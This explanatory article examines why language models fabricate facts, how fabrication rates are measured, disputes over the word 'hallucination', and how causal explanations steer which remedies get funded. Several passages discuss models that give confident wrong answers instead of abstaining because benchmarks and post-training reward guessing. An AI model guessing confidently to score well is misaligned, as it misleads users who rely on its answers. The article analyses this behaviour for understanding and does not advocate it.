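# How explanations of language model fabrication shape which fixes are funded and tried

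## What does it mean for a language model to fabricate?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, and some of that text is false. A fabrication is a false statement that is plausible and specific, such as a wrong date or a court case that never happened. Researchers and the press more often call it a hallucination. People disagree about what causes fabrication, and the disagreement matters because each supposed cause suggests a different fix.

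*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three assistants on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters. No assistant said that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation. Such answers are not unusual. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models for the meaning of concepts that do not exist, and they supplied one about a third of the time.

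### How an answer comes about

The process starts with pretraining. Developers take a very large collection of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts each next piece of text well from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or parts of words. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in turn:

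p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Training raises this product for the passages in the collection. The objective has no term for truth. A true sentence gains probability because people wrote it or things like it.

A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to act like one in post-training, using example conversations, people's judgements of which reply is better, and rewards for answers that pass some check. During this stage, a model can learn or lose the habit of abstention, which means declining to answer.

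When a user asks a question, the model computes only probabilities for the next token. Decoding uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Its best-known setting is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At T = 0.5, the most likely word rises to 78 per cent and the least likely falls to 2 per cent. At T = 2, their probabilities are 47 and 19 per cent. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text more varied and less predictable, which is why Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, treats the setting as a trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy.

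Many assistants also use retrieval. Before the model answers, other software searches the web or a private archive and puts the documents it finds into the prompt, so the model can answer from them.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to show how these steps can produce a fabrication. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Pretraining has made a date very likely after the words "was born on", but no particular date is favoured, so the probability spreads over 365 days. Decoding selects one of these dates, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. Unless post-training has made "I don't know" the more likely continuation, or retrieval has brought in the right page, the user will almost certainly receive a precise but false date.

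Six competing explanations place the fault at different points on this path. The bad-data explanation is that the training text contains errors and contradictions, which the model reproduces. The compression explanation is that the parameters cannot hold everything in the text, so the model loses details and replaces them with plausible reconstructions. The missing-knowledge explanation is that the fact was absent from the text, or too rare or too recent to leave a usable trace, so the model guesses. The random-choice explanation is that decoding can draw an unlikely and false word. The incentive explanation is that post-training and the tests developers use to compare models give a guess some chance of credit and an abstention none. The architectural explanation is that a next-word predictor has no part that checks statements against the world, so no adjustment along the path can remove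 the fault. The matching remedies are, in order, cleaner text, a larger model, retrieval, a lower temperature, new scoring rules and a different architecture.

The PGGB answers fit several of these explanations. The acronym is obscure, so the assistants may have lacked the relevant knowledge. They also guessed when they could have abstained, which is consistent with incentives that reward guessing. Bad data seems the least likely explanation, since probably few web pages expand PGGB in any of those three ways. One example can't show which explanation is right, though most people encounter the problem through a single striking case.

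### Counting fabrications

Measuring fabrication takes care because researchers use one name for different quantities. For example, two models might be asked the same 100 factual questions, where Model A almost always answers and Model B often abstains.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 40% | 35% |
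| Wrong ÷ all responses that were not correct | 83% | 23% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong ÷ questions answered | 56% | 30% |

Model A ranks higher on accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many false answers, because binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstentions. The same reversal occurs with real models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and only 20.8 per cent wrongly, because it abstained on the rest.

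Papers calculate the "hallucination rate" with different denominators. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct ones. By that method, Model A's rate is 83 per cent. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) also calls its measure the hallucination rate but divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives Model A a rate of 50 per cent.

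The AA-Omniscience version of the hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer. It measures restraint well but is a poor guide to how many falsehoods a user will meet. Suppose Model B learns the answers to ten questions on which it used to abstain. Its wrong answers stay at 15, but the responses that are not correct fall from 65 to 55, so its hallucination rate rises from 23 to 27 per cent even though the model has improved.

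A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whose 70 per cent forecasts should be followed by rain about 70 per cent of the time. Model B got 35 of its 50 answers right, so 70 per cent confidence in each would be well calibrated. Model A got 40 of 90 right, so the same confidence would be far too high. A well-calibrated model can still fabricate. In the birthday example, a model that doesn't know the date and gives each one a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but the date it produces in decoding is still almost certainly false.

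### Errors that resemble fabrication

Other errors are often called by the same name but need different treatment. A model can contradict a document the user supplied. Šekrst, drawing on an earlier survey, cites a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source says 2019. In the survey literature, this is an "intrinsic" hallucination, while an "extrinsic" one is an added claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and which may be true. Retrieving more documents makes little sense as a fix for the Ebola error, since the right date was already in the prompt.

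A model can also repeat a common falsehood because it appeared often in the training text, or make a mistake in reasoning or in a simple operation. Kalai and colleagues mention counting the letters in a word, which is hard for models because they process tokens rather than letters. Better documents would not help much with letter counting either.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, object to putting such different mechanisms in one category. They focus on answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their detector samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the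 same thing and measures how much the meanings vary. This catches arbitrary errors but not a misconception that the model repeats every time, because then the samples all agree.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's errors by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the correct answer, the information was accessible in the model, and they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If the model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty in at least one version, they do not count the case as hallucination. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels, but a "confabulation" label is always provisional because another paraphrase might produce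 the correct answer.

When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods, those meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. They also audited 91 papers. Fifteen per cent of the papers concluded that models need external knowledge, but most of those had never tested whether a different phrasing or setting would have removed the error, so they had not checked whether the knowledge was missing.

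The labels can mislead because researchers define them differently. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for an error that changes from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues (2026) use it only for an error that no attempt corrects. The sotorasib answer is a confabulation in the 2024 paper but would be a semantic illusion under the 2026 definition. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers.

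### Where the word "hallucination" came from

In image processing, "hallucination" was at first a term of praise, or at least a neutral one. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traces it to a 1985 thesis by Eric Mjolsness, whose network produced clean fingerprint patterns from random input. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade described an algorithm that sharpened low-resolution pictures of faces by "hallucinating" the extra pixels. These systems were meant to invent detail. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, also find an early, constructive sense in computer vision, and a later one that refers to errors such as detecting objects that are not there. The word has since become negative even in image sharpening, where *Hallucination Score* (2025) uses it for generated detail that looks wrong beside the original.

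In work on text, "hallucination" had a negative sense from early on. The account of a positive term that later turned negative leaves this out. Pearson found a 1982 report by John Tait on a program that summarised English texts. Tait wrote of a "hallucination of matches" when the program found what it expected in a text regardless of what the text said. His complaint, which is still relevant, was that the program gave no sign of difficulty. He thought it would probably do better to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

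The modern usage of "hallucination" spread through a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and through research on machine translation later that decade. Kim and colleagues recount that researchers on text generation first used the term for output unfaithful to a source, and that with large language models many came to use it for factual error. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 records that define the term and found no consistent definition, and some descriptions contradicted each other.

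### The dispute over the word

Psychiatrists raised some of the earliest complaints about the term "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues report that Søren Østergaard and a co-author objected to it because a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and language models have no senses. The two also argued that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia by linking the illness to a machine's faults. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share the worry about stigma in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* and propose "AI misinformation" instead.

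Other critics care more about how the word "hallucination" affects people's understanding of the machine. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that it can obscure the mechanism, since a fictitious citation is a statistically likely sequence of words, not a misperception. They add that developers can benefit from the word's human associations and fall back on a narrow technical meaning when someone objects. Pearson discusses a related charge, that the word excuses developers by presenting falsehoods as lapses in a system that otherwise reports the world reliably, but doubts that anyone chose it for that purpose, given how old it is. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* goes further and holds that the metaphor slows progress towards reliable systems. That is a claim about behaviour, and only experiments or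 a documentary record could support it.

The rival words also imply explanations. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, expect a more careful metaphor to bring new ways of understanding the technology, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list them among the supporters of "confabulation". The word suggests that the model lacks knowledge and that the remedy is to supply it. However, models resemble patients only in behaviour. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different, and that language models lack the episodic memory whose gaps a patient fills.

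Carl Bergstrom and other scholars use "bullshit" to mean speech produced with indifference to truth. Applied to language models, the term implies that the same process produces true and false answers, so correcting individual facts will not fix the fault, which lies in the aim of the whole system. This seems about right as a description of pretraining. It fits less well with a model like GPT-5-mini, which abstained on some SimpleQA questions and made far fewer errors than o4-mini, with only slightly fewer correct answers. This suggests that post-training can make a model's answers depend on how likely they are to be right, though a comparison of two different models cannot prove it.

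The term "fabrication" does not imply a particular cause of the error. Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40 per cent preferred it. However, *Confabulation* (2024) reports the objection that the word hints at malicious intent.

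## How can an explanation of an error decide which fix is tried?

The rival names and explanations for fabrication suggest different remedies, but that matters only if somebody acts on them. People who fund, build and regulate language models might choose a remedy because of what they believe causes fabrication, or choose it for other reasons and find an explanation afterwards. Political scientists have argued over these two possibilities for decades, mostly in areas like crime, disease and transport, and psychologists have tested part of the question in experiments.

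### Causal stories and blame

In her influential article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a hardship becomes a political problem only when people come to see it as something that human action caused and could change. A causal story is the account that leads them to see it that way. Stone sorted these stories into four types by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. Each type has a counterpart among explanations of fabrication.

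| Type of cause | Action and result | Explanation of fabrication | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Unguided action, unintended result | Decoding happened to draw an unlikely and false word | Nobody | Tolerate some errors, or lower the temperature |
| Mechanical | Unguided action, intended result | A next-word predictor produces plausible text, as its designers meant it to | The designers, indirectly | A different architecture |
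| Inadvertent | Purposeful action, unintended result | Developers wanted tests to measure knowledge and ended up rewarding guesses | Those who wrote and used the tests, for an oversight | New scoring rules |
| Intentional | Purposeful action, intended result | Companies knowingly sell assistants that guess, because confident answers please customers | The companies | Fines, lawsuits or compulsory warnings |

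The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives hurricanes as an example of accidental causes, and cigarette makers that kept selling after seeing evidence of harm as an example of intentional ones. Its example of an inadvertent cause is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an American law meant to close achievement gaps between pupils. The law's emphasis on reading and mathematics led schools to teach to the test and neglect art, history and music. OpenAI similarly argues that language models guess because tests reward guessing.

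The chapter's mechanical example, a false missile warning that the state of Hawaii sent its residents in 2018, is less clear-cut. A person had made the mistake, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. This moved part of the blame from a person to a machine, although nobody disputed the facts.

Explanations of fabrication can change type in the same way. A false word drawn at random looks like an accident until someone points out that a developer chose the sampling temperature. Errors in the training text could be an accident of what people happened to write, an oversight by a company that collected the text carelessly, or the work of someone who planted falsehoods on purpose. The technical explanation is the same in all three cases, but people demand different things in response, so knowing that a regulator or a judge blamed "bad data" isn't enough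 to tell what they will demand.

Stone also held that a causal story gives some people the authority to fix the problem. In a later book, *Policy Paradox*, she called conflicts over these stories "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". If fabrication comes from missing knowledge, the natural choice to fix it is firms that sell search tools and databases. If it comes from the tests, the choice is the people who write them, and if companies do it knowingly, it is the courts.

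Blame can also influence which explanation people accept. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) reports four studies in which several things contributed to a bad outcome, and people tended to pick the most blameworthy act as the main cause. In one study, participants named a speeding driver as the primary cause of his accident more often when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, although his motive made no difference to how the accident happened. By the same tendency, a critic who already thinks badly of AI companies may find explanations that make those companies culpable more convincing than the evidence warrants, though Alicke's studies concerned people, not companies or software.

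### Diagnosis and treatment in one sentence

Stone studied political conflict, while the communication scholar Robert Entman studied texts. In *Framing* (1993), he defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of it. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists during the Cold War presented a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned them, and recommended American support for the other side. Readers who accepted that the rebels were the cause were already close to accepting the remedy.

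A frame need not do all four things, and a single sentence can do several. For example, "The chatbot got the date wrong because it had no access to the records" gives a cause and makes access to the records the obvious fix. It also leaves out the possibility that the chatbot could have declined to answer. Entman thought such omissions were as important as what a frame includes. He wrote that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two options on Iraq: war soon, or sanctions with war probably to follow. Politicians and journalists argued hard over those two, but negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up. Similarly, people debating whether a larger model or a better search engine will supply the missing facts can overlook the option of having the model decline to answer.

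Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show that framing affects decisions. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. When the researchers described the first programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 per cent chose it when the researchers said that 400 people would die under it.

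The effect is large, but it is only indirect evidence about fabrication. Neither version of the question gave a cause for the disease, so the experiment shows that wording can change which remedy people choose, but not that a causal explanation can. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader, because readers have ideas of their own. Even many articles that describe fabrication as a memory problem are therefore weak evidence that this description led an engineer to add a database.

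### Is crime a beast or a virus?

A closer test would give two groups of people the same facts but suggest a different cause to each. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky designed such a test around metaphors for crime in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). To learn which remedies the metaphors would suggest if taken literally, they first asked 28 people to imagine either a virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, through measures such as vaccination and public education. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

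The researchers then gave other participants a short report on crime in Addison, an invented American city, and asked what the city should do. In one of the experiments, two versions of the report differed only in whether they called crime a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Of those who read "beast", 71 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". Most people in both groups favoured enforcement, but the metaphor shifted the share by 17 percentage points.

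In a later experiment in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) showed 226 participants both metaphors together and asked them to match a crime programme to each. Participants matched the beast with an enforcement programme 87 per cent of the time. Enforcement made up 63 per cent of all choices, so the figure for the virus must have been about 39 per cent. This shows that people can see which remedy belongs with which metaphor when asked to compare the two, but not that a single metaphor sways them without their noticing.

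Steen and colleagues (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that the original design had isolated the effect of the metaphor. It had no version without a metaphor, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had increased support for enforcement or the virus metaphor had reduced it. The report also contained other figurative language that might have strengthened the effect, such as the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened". Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that included a version with no metaphor and versions without the supporting language. In two of them, they also asked for people's preferences before they read the report. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever version people read.

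The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied with three opinion surveys and two further experiments. Their 2015 paper, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that views on crime had since shifted and that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. They concluded that such research needs up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled materials. An effect that depends on these things may be real, but it is probably not strong. The participants also read only one paragraph about a fictional city and had nothing to lose by choosing badly. An engineer who chooses a remedy for fabrication knows far more about the subject, can test the remedy, and has a budget. A single word would probably matter less to the engineer, and perhaps more to a member of the public or a legislator who has only read about the problem.

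LaCroix and colleagues argue that ambiguous, human-sounding terms have helped AI attract investment and institutional support. They recall that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to win attention and funding for a summer workshop. They add that a term can have this effect even if its users do not mean to mislead anyone. McCarthy's term is a plausible example of a label chosen to attract funders, but it names a whole field rather than explaining an error.

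Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar may lead readers to expect a program to have intentions. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb puts the program in the place of a human speaker. They concede that such wording might strengthen the habit of seeing machines as human without causing it. Neither they nor LaCroix and colleagues test what happens when the same error has a different name, since the first paper is a narrative review and the second a conceptual argument. A direct experiment would show everyone the same wrong answer, call it a hallucination, a fabrication or a software fault depending on the group, and ask whom they blame and which fix they would pay for.

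### Remedies in search of a problem

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, disputes the order assumed so far, in which people start with a problem, settle on a cause and then look for a remedy. It describes organisations such as universities, where goals are vague, nobody fully understands how the work gets done, and the people taking part in decisions keep changing. In its model, problems, solutions and participants arrive at a decision more or less independently, like rubbish thrown into the same can, and the outcome depends a good deal on which of them happen to be there together. Such an organisation contains "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer", meaning that somebody has a product or a favourite idea and is waiting for a chance to use it.

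John Kingdon applied the model to American government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams: problems that worry people, proposals that specialists have been working on, and political events such as elections. Now and then a window opens, perhaps after a disaster, and an advocate, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, uses it to attach a proposal to a problem. Federal support for urban mass transit is one of his examples. Its advocates kept proposing trains and buses but changed their explanation of what was wrong with cities, from traffic congestion to pollution and then to excessive energy use.

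People may favor an explanation of fabrication because it supports a fix they already sell or work on. Search engines and databases existed long before chatbots, and a company that sells vector databases, which let software search text by meaning, has a commercial reason to think that models fabricate because they lack knowledge. An investor has the same reason to write this in a memo. Laboratories were already building larger models, so an explanation that called for more scale would suit them. OpenAI's incentive argument puts much of the fault in tests that the whole field uses, which is more comfortable for the company than blaming its own products. Researchers who have spent years on calibration will also tend to see a calibration problem. These interests don't make the explanations false.

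The two accounts can be combined fairly easily. Knaggård (2013) argues in *Framing the Problem* that how people frame a problem sets the conditions under which an entrepreneur can attach a solution to it. On this view, an explanation may determine which existing remedy gets used, even if it creates no new ones. Someone selling a search tool can easily argue for it if people think models fabricate because they lack knowledge, but has almost no argument if people blame badly designed tests.

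Kingdon's framework does not easily explain long periods in which nothing changes. To address this, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) draws on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who used the term "policy monopoly" for an arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. Change can come when new people gain access to those decisions. If something similar holds in AI, an explanation could lose its influence because different people began to choose the tests or approve the funding, even without new evidence about whether it is true.

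Sometimes the explanation changes and policy does not obviously follow. *Measles, Media and Memory* used Stone's types to study how two American newspapers covered measles. Soon after the vaccine arrived, the papers treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed inadvertent causes, such as parents who did not understand vaccination and officials who did not realise what budget cuts would do. In the last phase they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had linked stories about intentional causes with conservatives, but over the same years vaccination policy became more liberal, as the federal government took a larger role in providing and overseeing vaccines.

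This is good evidence against assuming that policy follows press coverage, but the mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because whether a remedy fits an explanation depends partly on who classifies the remedies. State policies also gave local authorities more power to require vaccination, which is a reasonable response to people who refuse on purpose.

### Four tests of steering

Campbell (2002) reviewed research on ideas and policy and found that studies often do a poor job of identifying how an idea led to a decision. Campbell recommended finding out which actors promoted the idea and under what institutional conditions they had influence. A study of fabrication needs to establish steering, meaning an explanation's documented influence on which remedy someone funded, built or demanded. Four questions help distinguish steering from coincidence.

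1. **Did the decision-maker state the explanation at the time?** A memo, a release note, a court filing or the text of a law can answer this. An interview given years later is much weaker, since people tidy up their reasons. A private document is usually better than a press release, because a company may give the public a reason that played no part in its decision.

2. **Did the explanation come before the remedy?** If engineers were already using a technique when the explanation became popular, the explanation cannot have produced it. It may still have helped the technique to spread. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found this pattern in American aviation security, where measures adopted quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 drew on ideas that people had debated after earlier air disasters.

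3. **Would the remedy have been adopted anyway for cost or convenience?** Retrieval lets an assistant discuss this morning's news and link to its sources, so companies would have wanted it even if models never fabricated. Lowering the temperature costs almost nothing, and a developer might do it on the strength of a vague suspicion. An expensive remedy with no other use would be much better evidence of belief. This question rarely has a certain answer, though it helps to find a similar company that rejected the explanation and look at what it did.

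4. **Did money or effort move when the explanation changed?** Mass transit fails here, because its advocates kept the remedy and replaced the reason. A laboratory that stopped buying data and began rewriting its tests soon after its researchers changed their minds would pass. The difficulty is that new explanations often arrive together with new technology, and the technology may be what moved the money.

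If someone cites an explanation of an error as their reason for choosing a fix, that alone shows only how they justified the choice. If they also gave the explanation before choosing, it probably influenced them. The evidence is strong when they change their mind about the explanation, their spending then changes, and nothing else accounts for the change.

An explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb. President Clinton set up a commission on aviation safety and security, which recommended machines to detect explosives in luggage, and Congress funded them that autumn. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 had already led to similar proposals, but the suspicion of a second bomb helped to get the machines funded. In 2000 accident investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded,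 probably because of an electrical fault.

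## Is false or noisy training data to blame?

The bad-data explanation is older than chatbots. Researchers developed it while working on programs that translate sentences, summarise articles or describe tables. They trained these programs on pairs of a source and a reference, the output a person wrote for that source. Many references contained statements that the source did not support.

This source-reference mismatch can teach a model to fabricate even when every reference is true. Training raises the probability of each reference given its source. If journalists' summaries often mention a year that the article leaves out, a model does better in training when it adds years too. The journalist knew the right year, but the model may be unable to infer it and adds a plausible one.

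### Mismatched pairs

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the idea by adding about 21,000 pairs of unrelated sentences to a dataset of 160,000 German and English sentence pairs. They then checked by hand how the resulting models translated 21 sentences. The German-to-English model hallucinated on none of them without the added pairs and on 33 per cent with randomly mismatched pairs. When the added pairs instead repeated 21 English sentences a thousand times each beside unrelated German ones, it hallucinated on 43 per cent, and most of those outputs were copies of English sentences from the training data. One such model translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

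The test used only 21 sentences, and the effect was weaker from English to German, at 14 and 10 per cent. But the researchers changed little except the training data, so this is good evidence that mismatched pairs can cause fabrication. The models' scores on the ordinary test set, which measure overlap with human translations, barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

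Raunak and colleagues traced another kind of hallucination to memorisation. They put a common word in front of sentences from the training data and looked for translations that changed completely. This happened with 51 of the 100 sentences the model had memorised most strongly, and with one of 100 others picked at random.

In summarisation, the training data already contained summaries with facts missing from their articles. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied a collection of 226,711 BBC articles in which the "summary" is the sentence that introduces the article. Journalists often put facts in that sentence that they don't repeat in the rest of the article. Three annotators read the summaries that four systems produced for 500 articles, along with the journalists' own sentences, and marked anything the article did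 not support.

| Share of summaries containing | Four systems | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Added material that is not in the article | 63–72% | 73% |
| Misrepresented material from the article | 17–20% | 7% |
| Either kind | 73–79% | 77% |

The systems added unsupported material about as often as the journalists did, as we'd expect if the systems had learned the habit from them. But more than 90 per cent of the systems' additions were false, whereas Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. For one article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, a system produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

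Mismatch explains the second row of the table less well, since the systems misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. The best of the four systems had the same training pairs as the others but had also been pretrained on a large amount of other text. Of its summaries, 27 per cent were fully supported, compared with 21 to 25 per cent for the rest. Maynez and colleagues concluded that the data were only part of the cause. Other researchers pointed to exposure bias, in which a model learns from correct text but in use has to continue from its own mistakes.

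### Cleaning the references

If bad references cause fabrication, the obvious remedy is to fix them, and another team at Google was already doing this. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) released a dataset of about 120,000 Wikipedia tables and sentences a month before the BBC study appeared. Both drew on the same earlier worries about mismatch.

The annotators began with a table and a Wikipedia sentence that seemed to describe it. They marked the cells that supported the sentence, deleted whatever the table did not support, and replaced unclear pronouns with names. A second group corrected the grammar. One original sentence reported that the German sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a national under-23 title before being selected for the 1995 World Championships. The table did not include the title, so the final version mentions only that she competed at the championships, individually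 and in the relay. Deletions changed 85 per cent of the sentences and cut their average length from 27 tokens to 16. The team dropped about 30 per cent of the sentences it had collected because the table did not support any part of them.

Human judges found 94 per cent of the cleaned references faithful to their tables, but only 76 and 74 per cent of the outputs from the two best models. Parikh and colleagues took this as strong evidence that models often produce unfaithful text even when their training references are clean.

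These figures look much better than those for the BBC summaries, but the tasks are too different to credit the cleaning for the gap. ToTTo marked which table cells to describe, while the BBC systems had to pick the main point of a whole article. A fair test would be to train the same model on the sentences before and after cleaning. Annotators had cleaned ToTTo's sentences, but *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports that its inputs are often faulty. It also cites an earlier study of another dataset, in which better inputs led to better outputs. Some of the errors that Parikh and colleagues blamed on the models may therefore come from the data.

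### Garbage in, garbage out

A simpler, popular version of the explanation is that models repeat the internet's errors. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey, gives a scholarly form of it, arguing that weaknesses in training data usually show up as hallucinations and listing better data among the ways to prevent them. Its examples stretch the idea, as when it notes that models asked in Arabic tend to mention Western food and drink, such as ravioli and whiskey, which is a bias but not a false statement. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) more cautiously treats noisy, outdated or contradictory text as one possible contributor among several.

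Suppose that 70 per cent of the passages about knuckle-cracking in a training collection repeat the myth that it causes arthritis. A model that has learned the collection perfectly will give the myth a probability of 70 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 84 per cent, because the myth is the more likely continuation. A model that fits its training text more closely will also repeat the myth more reliably.

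In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such answers "imitative falsehoods" and wrote 817 questions to provoke them, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. The best model they tested was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It avoided false statements on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

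Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

This result is suspect for two reasons. The test counts "no comment" as truthful, which may have favored the smaller models because their answers were less informative. The researchers had also removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which made the test harder for that model in particular. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not get credit for vague answers, and the pattern appeared in a family of models that was not used to choose the questions. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each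 question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The misconceptions, rather than the form of the questions, therefore seem to be the main reason larger models did worse on the original test.

In 2021, Lin and colleagues thought that larger models alone would help less than fine-tuning, a form of post-training, with a goal other than imitating the web. They did not recommend cleaner text. Their view of fine-tuning has held up fairly well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5 after pretraining, but much better after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. The pretraining text was the same before and after this step, so it can't account for the improvement. Any test questions in the feedback data could have inflated the gain, and OpenAI did not check for them.

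By 2025, larger models no longer tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to improve with size even before post-training. Post-trained models still do substantially better than equally capable models without post-training.

Post-training does not always help, though. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent in the models it tested, mostly during training on example answers. The benefit probably depends on whether developers reward truthful answers or merely pleasant ones.

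### Filters, synthetic text and licences

The bad-data explanation clearly influenced some research. Parikh and colleagues wrote at the time that noisy references made it hard to separate a model's weaknesses from faults in the data, and they paid for a great deal of careful editing that would have had little point without that explanation, although part of their aim was to test it. The evidence of influence is weaker in translation. Raunak and colleagues suggested filtering out mismatched pairs, but Junczys-Dowmunt, one of the three, had published a filter for noisy translation data in 2018, so the remedy existed before their experiment and needed no new explanation.

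Developers of large language models clean training data mainly by filtering it. They use software to score web pages and keep the ones with high scores. These filters select for qualities such as educational value or good writing rather than truth, so a well-written page that repeats a medical myth could easily pass. Filtering also appeals to developers because it can produce a more capable model from less text and computing.

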